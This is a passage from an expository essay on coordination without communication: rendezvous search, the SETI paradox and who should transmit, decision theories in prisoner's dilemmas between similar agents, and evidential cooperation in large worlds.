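| Both stay | 1/9 | 0 |
| One stays, one tours | 4/9 | 1 |
| Both tour | 4/9 | 1/2 |

So they meet in two blocks out of three. In a successful block, they are equally likely to meet on either step, so they take 1.5 steps on average. They go through an average of half a failed block first, which adds one step and brings the total to 2.5. Players who chose a location at random at every step would take 3 steps on average, and players with agreed roles would take 1.5.

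Weber (2009), in *The optimal strategy for symmetric rendezvous search on K3*, proves that no strategy for identical players has an average meeting time below 2.5 steps. This is hard to prove because the average depends on the product of the two players' probabilities, which are the same for both, so many strategies that no small change can improve are still not the best. Weber therefore lowers some entries in the table of costs for every pair of plans, choosing them so that the lowest possible average can be calculated exactly. That average is 2.5, the same as the Anderson–Weber value. Since the real costs are at least as high as those in the altered table, no strategy can do better in the real problem.

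Even with three locations, the strategy with the shortest average meeting time does not give the best chance of meeting by every deadline. Players using this Anderson–Weber strategy have a 1/9 chance of not having met after four steps, and another strategy reduces this to 1/10.

### Four or more locations

With four locations, the Anderson–Weber strategy works best when players stay home about 32% of the time, but even then it is no longer optimal. Weber (2009), in *The Anderson–Weber strategy is not optimal for symmetric rendezvous search on K4*, improves on it by making some of a player's tours depend on earlier ones. Over four tours, a player repeats one tour three times with probability 1/3 and otherwise makes four different tours. When the players start at different locations, this saves about 0.00015 of a step out of 3.425.

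Cembrano and colleagues have found a better strategy for any number of locations from four up. They group the blocks in threes and change only the third block in each group, and only for a player who toured in the first two and is about to tour again. If the first two tours began at the same location, the third begins there too, and if they began at different locations, the third begins at a location different from both.

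This helps for roughly the same reason as the original strategy. Repeating a starting point is like waiting, and varying it is like searching, so even when both players are touring, they have another chance to end up in different roles.

With four locations and different starting points, the saving is about 0.00125 of a step, more than eight times Weber's but still only 0.04% of the total, which is too small to notice in practice. The result matters mainly because the question had been open since 1990, and nobody yet knows the best strategy for four locations.

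For large n, the Anderson–Weber strategy takes about 0.829n steps, compared with n/2 for players who have agreed on their roles. Dani and colleagues prove that identical players need at least about 0.638n. Identical players therefore take at least a quarter longer than players with agreed roles, and about two thirds longer with the best known strategies.

Agents with a deadline may care more about whether they meet at all. Dani and colleagues found a strategy that almost always succeeds within 4n steps when n is large enough, whereas the Anderson–Weber strategy leaves a fixed chance of failure. With many locations, that chance is only about 0.5%, because each Anderson–Weber block fails about 27% of the time and all four blocks in a row must fail. The bound on the new strategy's failure rate shrinks only in proportion to 1/log n, so n may have to be enormous before the new strategy does better.

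### When everyone listens

In *The SETI Paradox*, the radio engineer Alexander Zaitsev applies the problem of roles to the search for other civilizations, arguing that searching is pointless if nobody wants to transmit. When he wrote, astronomers on Earth had spent several years of observing time on about 100 search programs, but people had deliberately transmitted for only 37 hours in all. If other civilizations behave the same way, there may be many of them but almost nothing to hear. He suggests adding a factor to the Drake equation for the fraction of civilizations able to communicate that actually send messages.

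*Rationale for METI* (messaging extraterrestrial intelligence), published in 2011, describes a scenario in which each civilization's own search leaders frighten it into thinking that transmission is too risky, so "everyone is listening and no one is speaking".

The argument is strongest for deliberate beacons. Even if no civilization chose to transmit, a listener might still pick up signals leaked by accident or see pollution in a planet's atmosphere.

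A small model shows how the burden of transmitting can lead to silence. Suppose Alice and Bob each gain 1 if one transmits while the other listens, and transmitting reduces the sender's payoff by c whether or not anybody hears. If Bob transmits with probability q, Alice's expected payoff is q if she listens and 1 − q − c if she transmits. When c is less than 1, these payoffs are equal at q = (1 − c)/2. In the mixed equilibrium, both transmit with this probability, and they make contact with probability (1 − c²)/2.

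| Cost of transmitting | Chance that each transmits | Chance of contact |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 37.5% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 9.5% |
| 1 or more | 0% | 0% |

If the cost is between 1 and 2, the two sides' combined benefit from contact exceeds the cost, but neither will bear it alone. Under the break-even rule, the highest cost Alice can justify is even lower if she is unsure whether Bob exists.

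### Mutual detectability

Kerins, an astrophysicist, looks for a difference between civilizations that could tell them who should transmit. Kerins (2020), in *Mutual detectability*, proposes four rules:

1. Look for partners where each side can see evidence that the other might exist.
2. Use the same kind of evidence on both sides, so that each can judge how good the other's evidence is.
3. Keep the evidence simple and base it on the planets and stars themselves, not on anyone's instruments.
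4. The side with better evidence about the other should transmit.

His main example uses planets that cross their stars. Some observers who can see Earth cross the Sun may live on planets that we can see cross their own stars. Each side can then calculate how strong a signal its own planet provides and compare it with the signal it sees from the other planet. The distance cancels because it is the same in both directions.

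The strength of the signal depends on how bright the star is, what share of its light the planet blocks, and how much of the time the planet spends in front of it. Consider an Earth-sized planet that is about as warm as Earth but orbits a dim red star with 8% of the Sun's brightness. The star is only 0.6 times as wide as the Sun, so the planet blocks a larger share of its light. To be warm enough, the planet must also orbit close in, with a year of about 33 days, so it crosses more often. Kerins's formulas give these values:

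| Quantity | Relative to Earth and the Sun |
|---|---|
| Brightness of the star | 0.08 |
| Share of light that the planet blocks | 2.8 |
| Share of time that the planet spends crossing | 2.1 |
| Strength of the signal (the product) | about 0.47 |

We therefore see a signal about half as strong as the one that observers on the planet get from Earth. They have the better evidence, so the fourth rule makes them the transmitters. More generally, for planets about as warm as Earth, the other side should transmit if

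R < L^(−1/7),

where R is the planet's radius compared with Earth's and L is its star's brightness compared with the Sun's. Around the dim star in the example, this covers planets up to about 1.5 times Earth's width. Around a star brighter than the Sun, even an Earth-sized planet would make us the transmitters.

Dim stars are far more common than bright ones, and small warm planets may also be more common around them. Kerins therefore expects that our role will usually be to listen, and thinks there may be a thousand or more suitable planets still to find. When he wrote, however, only one of the 74 known crossing planets with roughly Earth's temperature was in the right part of the sky: K2-155 d, about 200 light years away. Its star is dim, but the planet is larger than Earth, and its signal is 3.3 times as strong as Earth's. The rule therefore requires us to transmit to it.

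The method depends on both sides choosing similar evidence. If the other side compares planets by their atmospheric chemistry, the two may assign the roles differently, so that both or neither transmit. Even if they use the same measure, small errors could lead them to disagree when their planets give nearly equal signals. Kerins also considers whether an advanced civilization would already know about every nearby planet and no longer care how easy each was to find. He replies that a civilization at that stage would probably not continue this kind of search for long.

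His argument from incentives is less convincing. He thinks the side with better evidence has more reason to make contact, so silence is unlikely to last if civilizations are common. But better evidence that Bob exists gives Alice more reason to listen as well as to transmit. In the model above, such evidence lowers the ratio of the cost of transmitting to the value of contact, which will end the silence only if that ratio falls below 1. The rule still works as a focal point as long as both sides think of it, since it picks out one side.

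A rule that lets humans listen nearly all the time is also somewhat suspicious, because astronomers on planets around dim stars might prefer a different one.

### The danger of transmitting

The listener in this arrangement takes little risk, but the transmitter may draw attention to itself. In 1974, after astronomers sent a message from the Arecibo radio telescope, the Nobel laureate Martin Ryle warned that any creatures out there might be malevolent or hungry, and called for an international ban. In a 1989 declaration, the International Academy of Astronautics asked that nobody reply even to a detected signal before international consultations.

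Cortellesi (2020), who supports transmitting to other civilizations, reviews the dispute in *Reworking the SETI Paradox*. Opponents argue that we know nothing about other civilizations' motives and that a hostile one might destroy Earth from a distance. Stephen Hawking compared sending messages to inviting European colonizers onto indigenous peoples' land, and thought humanity should mature first. John Gertz wants governments to ban deliberate signals to other stars that are more powerful than a television broadcast. Critics also say that people who transmit have no plan for receiving a reply.

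Some argue that it is too late to hide, because powerful military radars have operated since the early 1970s. Cortellesi adds that a civilization with good enough telescopes could detect industrial pollution in our atmosphere or the lights of our cities. Opponents doubt that anyone can pick up our stray radio signals, and expect these signals to fade as communication moves to cables and narrow beams.

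This answer proves less than its supporters would like. A message adds little danger if the civilization receiving it already knows we are here, but then it also tells that civilization little except that we want to talk. If the civilization doesn't know, a message could bring contact that would not otherwise happen, along with new danger. So the civilizations we would most like to reach are often the ones that don't yet know we exist.

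Cortellesi also argues that hostility would make little sense over such distances. A civilization able to cross space and take our resources could solve its problems more easily at home. If it is a thousand light years away, it can't know whether its attack would find humanity extinct or spread across twenty planetary systems. This makes conquest for resources seem unlikely, but a civilization that feared future rivals might see the same uncertainty as a reason to strike early. Nobody has evidence about how common such civilizations are.

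His reply about receiving an answer is stronger. A message to a star a hundred light years away leaves at least two centuries to build a receiver, and we would know roughly where and when to look. He is less persuasive against Hawking when he argues that if humanity isn't ready for contact, it shouldn't be listening either. We can hear a signal and still choose to stay silent, but we can't take back a message we have sent.

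The danger of transmitting therefore belongs in c, along with the cost of the equipment, so people who disagree about the danger will disagree about whether to transmit. The few people who would operate the transmitter may also tend to underestimate the danger, because everyone on Earth would share it.

### A procedure for dividing roles

Alice should first ask whether she can afford to do both jobs. Kerins accepts that the ideal is for both sides to transmit and listen, in which case they have no roles to divide. If she has to choose, she can proceed as follows:

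1. **Look for a difference that both sides can observe.** It should be large enough that measurement errors won't make them disagree. Alice's age or private opinion of her own abilities is no use if Bob cannot see it.
2. **Map the difference to the roles by a focal rule.** Knowing that Alice's star is brighter does not settle whether the brighter side transmits or listens. She needs a reason that Bob would also find natural, such as the idea that the side with better evidence should act on it.
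3. **Randomize if there is no such difference or no obvious rule.** Two agents should each use a probability of one half if the roles cost about the same. If exactly one of N agents must act, each should use 1/N.

Alice may be unsure whether Bob follows her rule. Let r be the chance that he does and s the chance that he follows the opposite one, and suppose that otherwise he tosses a fair coin. If Alice follows her rule, they get different roles with probability

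1/2 + (r − s)/2.

If Bob has a 40% chance of sharing her rule (r) and a 10% chance of reversing it (s), and otherwise tosses a coin, they have a 65% chance of taking different roles. Following the rule doesn't change her chance of success if Bob tosses a coin, so she should follow it whenever she thinks he is more likely to share it than to reverse it.

If Alice and Bob have no better way to choose roles than tossing coins, they can each divide the future into long periods and toss a fair coin for each one to decide whether to transmit or listen. If they have already solved the problems of direction and frequency, Alice has about a one-in-four chance of hearing Bob in any period, because he must have been transmitting and she must be listening when his signal arrives. Over ten periods, her chance of hearing him at least once is about 94%.

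## Treating one's own choice as evidence of another's

Thinking alike gets in Alice and Bob's way when they have to divide roles. It may help them when each would gain by letting the other down, as in a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs:

| Prisoner's dilemma | Bob: cooperate | Bob: defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Alice: defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating costs an agent 1 and gives the other agent 3, so both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

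Now suppose Alice and Bob are copies of one computer program, running on different planets with the same information. Unless one of them malfunctions, they will make the same choice, so they will get either 3 each or 1 each. Their choices are correlated because the same program produces both, even though no signal passes between them and neither choice causes the other. People disagree about whether Alice should use this correlation when she decides.

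### Superrationality

Hofstadter thinks she should, and not only if she is an exact copy. In 1983 he made an argument that applies to any group of rational agents in the same position:

1. If reasoning alone settles what to do, all of them will reach the same answer.
2. So either all of them cooperate or all of them defect.
3. Each of them gets more if all cooperate.
4. So each of them should cooperate.

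He calls agents superrational if they reason this way and take into account that the others do too.

Hofstadter compares this to arithmetic to show that it requires no hidden influence. A girl in New Hampshire and a boy in California who each divide 507 by 13 should both get 39. If the girl first writes 49 and then corrects herself, she will expect the boy to have written 39 too, but she won't think she changed his answer. In the same way, Hofstadter thinks Alice should cooperate even if Bob's answer is already in a sealed envelope in front of her.

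The argument also applies to a player in the trillionaire's lottery who is tempted to ignore a bad roll. If the players think alike, everyone else who rolled badly will also send a telegram, and nobody will win.

Whether superrational agents cooperate with certainty depends on the payoffs. If Alice and Bob each independently cooperate with the same probability p, each has an expected payoff of 1 + 2p, which is highest when p is 1. If the payoff for defecting alone were 10 instead of 4, each would expect 1 + 8p − 6p², which is highest, at about 3.67, when p is 2/3.

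The weak point is the move from the second step to the fourth. In *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn (2007) discusses a closely related argument, which starts from the principle that people in the same situation act in the same way. He agrees that cooperation can be rational but thinks the argument gets there too quickly, because two agents who both defect have also acted in the same way. To conclude that Alice should choose as if she were picking between the two matching outcomes, we need a theory of how to decide as well as a demonstration that she and Bob will match.

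### Three decision theories

According to causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should judge an act by what it causes. The best argument for it comes from Newcomb's problem, in which a being that predicts people's choices very accurately offers you two boxes. The first contains $1,000. The second contains $1 million if the being predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. *Scientific American* printed the case for taking both boxes, which is that the being has already acted, so the million is either in the box or not, and taking both gives you $1,000 more in either case.

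The political scientist Steven Brams and the philosopher David Lewis pointed out in the 1970s that a prisoner's dilemma against a similar opponent has much the same structure as Newcomb's problem. If Alice's and Bob's decisions are spacelike separated, nothing Alice does can affect whether Bob cooperates or defects. A friend who could see Bob's choice and cared only about Alice's payoff would want her to defect either way.

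On evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should judge an act by what she should expect to be true if she performs it. If Alice is an exact copy of Bob, she should expect 3 if she cooperates and 1 if she defects, so she should cooperate. The best argument for EDT is that two copies who follow it get 3 each, while two who follow CDT get 1 each and can predict this. Defenders of CDT reply that each cooperator could have got 1 more by defecting while the other cooperated.

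Functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017, evaluates the output of a decision procedure instead of a single act. Alice asks which output of her procedure would have the best results, given that Bob may be running the same one. She cooperates with a copy of herself, because if their shared procedure outputs "cooperate", both of them cooperate.

The best argument for FDT is that it distinguishes correlations that depend on your decision procedure from those that don't. Suppose smoking were harmless, but a gene caused both cancer and a tendency to smoke. Giving up smoking would be evidence that you lack the gene, but it wouldn't make you any healthier. EDT seems to favor giving up, which strikes most people as a mistake. FDT doesn't, because whether you have the gene doesn't depend on what your decision procedure outputs.

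| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | Take only the second | Take only the second |
| Harmless smoking and a cancer gene | Smoke | Give up, at first sight | Smoke |
| Prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |

(As Treutlein notes, some variants of CDT also favor cooperating with a copy.)

If Alice's program returns "defect" on a given input, it is mathematically impossible for that program to return "cooperate" on the same input. FDT still requires her to consider what would follow if it did, and there is no agreed method for doing this. It is also unclear how similar two programs must be to count as running the same procedure.

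The dispute matters less for partners who can prepare. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) points out that a common ancestor of two agents would want both to be able to cooperate. Even a designer who follows CDT would program two copies to cooperate, because the design causes both choices. The theories lead to different choices for agents who are already separated or who never had a common designer.

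### How strong the correlation has to be

Bob may only resemble Alice. Let q be the probability that he chooses as she does, whichever choice she makes. On EDT, she expects

3q if she cooperates, and q + 4(1 − q) = 4 − 3q if she defects.

Cooperating is better when 3q is greater than 4 − 3q, which means that q must exceed 2/3.

| Chance that Bob chooses as Alice does | Expected if she cooperates | Expected if she defects |
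|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 60% | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 66.7% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 100% | 3.0 | 1.0 |

The threshold depends on the payoffs, so q has to exceed 3/4 with the payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 used earlier for Earth and Mars, and 5/7 with the $5, $3, $1 and $0 in Hofstadter's version.

It is easy to misread q as the share of pairs who happen to match. Suppose 80% of people defect and everyone decides independently. Two people then match 68% of the time, which is more than two thirds. But if Alice cooperates, Bob still has only a 20% chance of cooperating, so she expects 0.6, compared with 1.6 if she defects. What matters is how much her own choice changes her estimate of his. If a is the probability that Bob cooperates given that she does, and b is the probability that he cooperates given that she defects, EDT favors cooperation when

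a − b > 1/3.

Suppose Bob has a chance s of running Alice's program, and otherwise decides independently of her. Then a − b equals s, so she should cooperate if s is more than 1/3. FDT gives the same threshold here. If Bob tosses a fair coin when he isn't a copy, s = 1/3 makes q exactly 2/3, so the two calculations agree.

The same correlation gives her a reason to choose High in Hi-Lo, where each player gets 2 if they match on High and 1 if they match on Low. If Bob matches her choice with probability q, she expects 2q from High and q from Low. High is better for any q above zero, so, unlike on the level-k account, she doesn't have to believe that anyone might pick at random.

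But the correlation doesn't help her choose between two equally good radio channels, because her expected payoff is q on either one. An exact copy will match her whichever she picks. Someone who only thinks like her may not, because they share ways of reasoning and neither has a reason to prefer one channel, so she still needs a focal point to coordinate with that person.

Similarity can also lead people to doubt one another. In a puzzle by the mathematician Bob Wolf, twenty people sit in separate rooms, each with a button. Anyone who presses it gets $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if even one person does, those who held back get nothing. When each of the other nineteen has an independent 90% chance of holding back, holding back is worth $135 on average. At 88% it is worth only $88, less than the sure $100. Hofstadter argues that a person who notices a slight doubt in herself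 will suspect the same doubt in everyone else, which gives her a much better reason to doubt. He calls this reverberant doubt and thinks that clever people may be more prone to it. EDT offers such a person a way out, because holding back despite her doubts is evidence that people like her will do the same.

### Dependency equilibrium

Nash equilibrium excludes this reasoning. Spohn and Radzvilas explain in *Dependency Equilibria Extending Nash Equilibria to Entangled Belief Systems* that it assumes choices are no evidence about each other if neither causes the other. Aumann's correlated equilibrium allows a shared signal to correlate choices, but an agent who considers departing from the signal still assumes that the others will follow it. The only correlated equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma is for both players to defect.

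Spohn drops that assumption. A dependency equilibrium is a joint probability distribution over everyone's actions in which every action an agent might take has the best expected result conditional on taking it. In symbols, for each action a that Alice takes with positive probability, and each alternative a′,

Σ P(b | a) · u(a, b) ≥ Σ P(b | a′) · u(a′, b),

where both sums run over Bob's actions b, and u is Alice's payoff. The same has to hold for Bob.

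For example, suppose Alice and Bob both cooperate with probability 1/3, both defect with probability 1/3, and otherwise choose differently, with each equally likely to be the one who defects. Whichever choice Alice makes, Bob matches it two thirds of the time. Her expected payoff is 2 whether she cooperates or defects, so this is a dependency equilibrium.

We can't check the condition directly if both are certain to cooperate, because it requires the probability that Bob cooperates given that Alice defects. Alice never defects, so this probability would be zero divided by zero. Spohn solves this by using a sequence of distributions that converge to the original one, each giving every combination of actions a positive probability. The condition then has to hold for the limits of the expected payoffs.

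To see that mutual cooperation qualifies, suppose both defect with a small probability ε, and each of the two mismatches has the much smaller probability ε².

| ε | Both cooperate | Both defect | Each mismatch | Alice expects from cooperating | Alice expects from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 88% | 10% | 1% | 2.97 | 1.27 |
| 0.01 | 98.98% | 1% | 0.01% | 2.9997 | 1.03 |
| Limit | 100% | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

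As ε shrinks, defections become rare, but when Alice does defect, Bob almost always does too. In the limit she compares 3 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, so cooperating is better. Spohn proves more generally that any combination of definite actions that is at least as good for both players as a Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium.

This depends heavily on the sequence. Suppose Alice and Bob each defected by mistake with probability ε, independently. Their choices would still approach certain cooperation as ε approached zero, but Bob would usually cooperate when Alice defected, so she would expect nearly 4 from defecting. The definition requires only that some suitable sequence exists. So whether it is reasonable for Alice to cooperate depends on what she believes about Bob in a case she is sure won't happen.

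The concept also doesn't determine which equilibrium Alice should expect. Mutual defection qualifies too, since every Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. In the two-channel radio game, even certain failure qualifies, because if Alice is sure that Bob will use the other channel whichever she picks, she has no reason to prefer either.

Spohn admits that the idea looks like causal nonsense, because each choice seems to depend on the other. He had put it aside for years for this reason, and had been "a fervent defender" of taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem since 1978. He answers that a correlation can come from a common cause. Alice's choice depends on her beliefs and desires as she decides, and something in the past may have shaped both hers and Bob's. Alice remains free to break this link, but then she defects and gives up the reason for cooperating. He offers this as a sketch,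 which still needs a full account of how an agent can reason about the causes of her own decision.

### Perfect prediction across space

In *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime*, Fourny (2019) also goes beyond Nash equilibrium, but by assuming that every agent is rational in every possible case and that the others always correctly predict its choices. If Alice had chosen differently, Bob would have predicted that instead. An outcome can therefore occur only if the agents would still bring it about knowing it was coming.

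When all the decisions are spacelike separated, we can find such an outcome by ruling out the others in rounds. In each round, work out the most that each agent can be sure of getting, counting only the outcomes that remain. Then remove every outcome that gives some agent less. In the prisoner's dilemma:

1. Alice can be sure of 1 by defecting. That rules out the outcome in which she cooperates alone and gets 0. The same argument for Bob rules out the outcome in which he cooperates alone.
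2. Only the two matches remain. Alice can now be sure of 3 by cooperating, which rules out mutual defection.

Mutual cooperation is the only outcome left. The method also applies to asymmetric games, and in symmetric games it agrees with Hofstadter's superrationality whenever it gives an answer. If no agent is indifferent between any two outcomes, at most one outcome survives. If one does, no other outcome would be better for one agent without being worse for another.

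Sometimes no outcome survives the elimination. Suppose Alice gets 3 and Bob 2 if both use channel 1, and Alice gets 2 and Bob 3 if both use channel 2. They get 1 each if Alice uses channel 1 and Bob channel 2, and nothing if they do the opposite. Two rounds of elimination leave only the two outcomes where their channels match. Alice can then be sure of 3 by using channel 1, which rules out a match on channel 2, while Bob can be sure of 3 by using channel 2, which rules out a match on channel 1. Perfect prediction therefore doesn't help with this kind of disagreement over which match is better, which also weakens focal points.

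Treating one's own choice as evidence of another's requires a weaker idea of free choice. The usual assumption is that if Alice had chosen differently, everything outside the future light cone of her choice would have stayed the same, including Bob's choice and her own past. Baczyk and Fourny (2023), in *Nashian game theory is incompatible with quantum physics*, require only that for each of her options there is some possible history in which she takes it. If Alice had defected, a different past would have led her to do so, and that past could also have led Bob to defect. This involves no backward causation, but Alice can't hold the rest of the world fixed while she compares her options.

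Baczyk and Fourny think this weaker freedom would also fit the experiments that break Bell's limit. But physicists can explain those experiments without giving up the stronger kind, so the results don't show that anyone can predict a distant agent's choice. Fourny's method also requires perfect prediction, whereas an agent who thinks Bob will match her with probability 0.8 can still use the EDT calculation.

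### Evidence and influence

Defenders of CDT object that all these proposals mistake evidence for influence. A falling barometer is evidence of a storm, but nobody can stop the storm by pushing the needle up. Similarly, Alice's cooperation may be good news about Bob, but in their view she should want to improve her situation rather than get good news about it.

Nobody here claims that Alice influences Bob. When the girl corrects her sum, only her belief about the boy's paper changes, and Hofstadter says the same about Alice and the envelope. The disagreement is about which possibilities Alice should compare. To conclude that she should defect, she has to give weight to the case in which she defects and Bob cooperates. If they are exact copies, she knows this won't happen. A defender of CDT answers that this outcome is still within her power, in the sense that Bob's choice doesn't prevent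 her from defecting.

The complaint seems weak for exact copies and stronger for agents who only resemble each other. Pushing a barometer's needle breaks its connection with the weather, because the push has nothing to do with air pressure. But if Bob is an exact copy of Alice, whatever leads her to defect is also at work in him, so their choices stay connected. If Bob only resembles Alice, we would need to know whether the connection survives when she reasons about it, which is the subject of the tickle defense.

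### Knowing one's own motives

The philosopher Ellery Eells developed the best-known version of the tickle defense in the early 1980s to defend EDT in cases such as the cancer gene. If the gene makes people smoke by giving them an urge, or tickle, then someone who notices the urge already has evidence that she carries the gene. Whether she then smokes is no further evidence about her genes, so on EDT she may as well smoke.

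The same reasoning can turn EDT against cooperation. Suppose a shared upbringing has left Alice and Bob both inclined to cooperate or both inclined to defect, with equal probability, and each independently acts on this inclination 90% of the time. Before Alice knows her inclination, her choice is good evidence about Bob:

| What Alice knows | Chance Bob cooperates if she does | Chance he cooperates if she defects | Expected if she cooperates | Expected if she defects |
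|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about her inclination | 82% | 18% | 2.46 | 1.54 |
| That she is inclined to cooperate | 90% | 90% | 2.70 | 3.70 |

Once she notices that she is inclined to cooperate, she knows that Bob is too, and her choice gives her no further evidence about what he will do. EDT then agrees with CDT that she should defect.

But the table assumes that Bob acts on his inclination. If he thinks as Alice does, he will also notice it, run the same calculation and defect, in which case she was wrong to give him a 90% chance of cooperating. Their choices now depend on what each concludes from the inclination, and Alice hasn't reached her conclusion yet. If Bob is an exact copy of her, she could remove the correlation only by knowing how her own reasoning will end, and by then she would have nothing left to decide. The tickle defense therefore works well when the common cause is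 a feeling she can notice beforehand, but badly when it is the reasoning itself.

### Beliefs that nothing can check

A more recent objection is that Alice's beliefs about the correlation rest partly on judgments she can't test. If she and Bob are complicated programs, neither can work out exactly what the other will do, so Alice has to use rules of thumb to judge how likely Bob is to cooperate if she does and if she doesn't. She will take only one of these actions, so she can test at most one of the two judgments. Two agents could therefore agree about everything they can check and still disagree about the correlation.

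Suppose Alice gives Bob a 30% chance of cooperating if she cooperates and a 5% chance if she defects. The difference is less than a third, so she defects. If Bob is her copy, he holds the same beliefs and defects too. They could play a thousand rounds, see every result, and find that the 5% was about right. But they would never test the 30%, because neither ever cooperates. The correct figure for a copy is close to 100%, and their mistake would lose them 2 each in every round.

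Random experimentation, the usual way to test a belief, can mislead here. If Alice cooperates because of a private coin toss, Bob's own toss probably won't have led him to cooperate too. She will get 0 and conclude that cooperating doesn't work, but the toss has broken the link between her choice and Bob's that she was trying to measure. Agents who can never observe each other would learn nothing from such a trial in any case.

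There are two partial replies. First, some of these beliefs have plenty of indirect support. Anyone who has watched identical programs run on identical inputs has good reason to expect the same output. Second, capable reasoners may converge on similar rules of thumb, because there may be few rules that work best on questions they can check. It is much less certain that these rules would also give the same answers about correlations between very different minds.

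The other reply is that believing in the correlation can make it true. Armstrong defines a self-confirming linking as a restriction on the agents' joint choices that will hold if both believe it. If Alice and Bob both believe they will choose alike, both cooperate, so they do choose alike. The belief that they will choose differently is not self-confirming, because each would then expect 0 from cooperating and 4 from defecting, and both would therefore defect.

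This suggests that Alice doesn't have to discover the correct correlation before she acts. But Armstrong notes that CDT also amounts to accepting a self-confirming linking, in which each agent treats the other's decision as independent. If Alice believes that they will choose alike and Bob believes that their choices are independent, she cooperates, he defects, and she gets 0. Both would prefer the first belief, but they still have to settle on the same one without communicating.

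### Whether people reason this way

Hofstadter tried his argument on twenty friends. Each had to choose once, by telephone and without consulting anyone, whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice applied in a game with each of the other nineteen. He told them in his letter to get as much money for themselves as possible. Each would have received $57 if all had cooperated and $19 if all had defected.

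Fourteen defected and received $43 each, while the six who cooperated received $15 each. Even the defectors got less than they would have if everyone had cooperated. Hofstadter also thought the six cooperated for the wrong reasons. One tossed a coin, and another didn't want a magazine to identify him as a defector.

One of the defectors, Scott Buresh, assumed the others were going through the same thoughts as he was. He felt drawn to cooperate about a third of the time, so he expected six or seven people to cooperate, which was almost exactly right. He then treated that number as fixed and defected, without taking his own final choice as evidence of what the others would choose.

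This was an informal test on one man's friends, and he later regretted that the letter did not stress that everyone was reasoning about everyone else. A better-controlled experiment by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, published in 1992, gives more support to evidential reasoning. Students played a series of one-time prisoner's dilemmas and sometimes learned the other player's choice before making their own. Only 3% cooperated when they knew the other player had defected, and 16% when they knew the other player had cooperated. When they didn't know, 37% cooperated.

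The students cooperated most often when they didn't know the other player's choice. A wish to repay kindness can't explain this, since it should have produced the most cooperation when they knew that the other player had cooperated. The pattern fits evidential decision theory (EDT). Once Alice knows what Bob did, her own choice is no longer evidence about it, so she should defect. But some students who didn't know the other player's choice may not have thought through what they would do in each case. And most students defected even when they didn't know that choice.

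### Programs that can see how similar they are

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues avoid the dispute between decision theories by looking at the people who design the agents. Each designer submits a program to play the prisoner's dilemma. Before choosing, each program receives a single number measuring how different the two programs are.

In their simplest example, which uses the payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, each program cooperates if the number it receives is no higher than its threshold. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. If both designers set a threshold of 1, both programs always cooperate.

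Suppose Alice's designer lowers her threshold to 0.9 so that she sometimes defects. The gap is now 0.1. Alice cooperates 80% of the time, which raises her average payoff by 0.2, but Bob now cooperates only 90% of the time, which lowers it by 0.3. Her average falls from 3 to 2.9, so two thresholds of 1 are a Nash equilibrium between the designers. Any other shared threshold between 0 and 1 is also an equilibrium, as is any pair of thresholds so low that both programs always defect.

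Oesterheld and colleagues then tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way. They used a harder version of the game, in which cooperating and defecting were both complicated functions that a network had to learn. Full cooperation gave each side −1, and full defection gave each side −5. They trained the two networks in turn, each to increase its own payoff against the other.

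| Training | Runs | Result | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting to each other from a random start | 26 | Generally mutual defection | −5.26 |
| First practicing against copies and random opponents, then adjusting to each other | 28 | Partial cooperation in 26 runs | about −2.77 |

After the practice stage the networks cooperated almost fully, but they partly unlearned this as they adjusted to each other, ending a little more than halfway from full defection to full cooperation. The practice stage mattered because a network gains nothing by cooperating with similar opponents unless its opponent does the same, and neither is likely to find such a complicated behavior by chance.

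These results show that programs can cooperate with partners who are similar but not identical, without reading each other's code. They don't show that Alice should cooperate because of a correlation alone. If her designer lowers her threshold, the number Bob receives goes up, which causes him to defect more often, and a designer who follows CDT would take that into account. Spacelike separated agents can use the method only if a trustworthy measurement of their similarity reached both of them beforehand and neither has changed since. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that agents might also recognize their similarity by knowing that they came from the same code base or a similar learning process. That could work for two machines with a common origin, but strangers would have to infer their similarity from their own reasoning.

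## Cooperating with agents who can never be observed

In a large enough universe, some agents Alice can never observe may reason much as she does but want different things. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is the proposal that she should compromise with their values, because doing so is evidence that they will compromise with hers. Caspar Oesterheld introduced the idea in 2017, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, and called it multiverse-wide superrationality, borrowing the term "superrationality" from Hofstadter.

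Suppose Alice's civilization mostly wants to increase knowledge, and Bob's, far beyond her horizon, mostly wants to prevent animal suffering. Both care about these things everywhere. Alice's civilization has already built its best observatories and libraries, so another would add little, but the same resources could spare a great many animals. Bob's civilization is in the opposite position. If each devoted some resources to the other's aim, there would be more knowledge and less suffering overall. But neither can propose this or check that the other has done it, and each would do better still if only the other compromised, which puts them in a prisoner's dilemma.

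### Five premises

The case for compromise needs all five of these premises:

| Premise | What follows if it is false |
|---|---|
| The universe contains very many agents whom Alice can never observe. | She has no partners, or too few to make up for what she gives up. |
| Some agents with other values reason enough like her that her choice is evidence of theirs. | Her help is a gift, and she should expect nothing in return. |
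| She and they care about what happens in places they cannot reach. | Nothing they do there matters to her, or nothing she does matters to them. |
| Each side can help the other's values a lot at a small cost to its own. | Everyone does best by simply pursuing their own values. |
| A rational agent should consider what her choice is evidence of, as well as what it causes. | Her help benefits only Bob's values, so she should keep her resources. |

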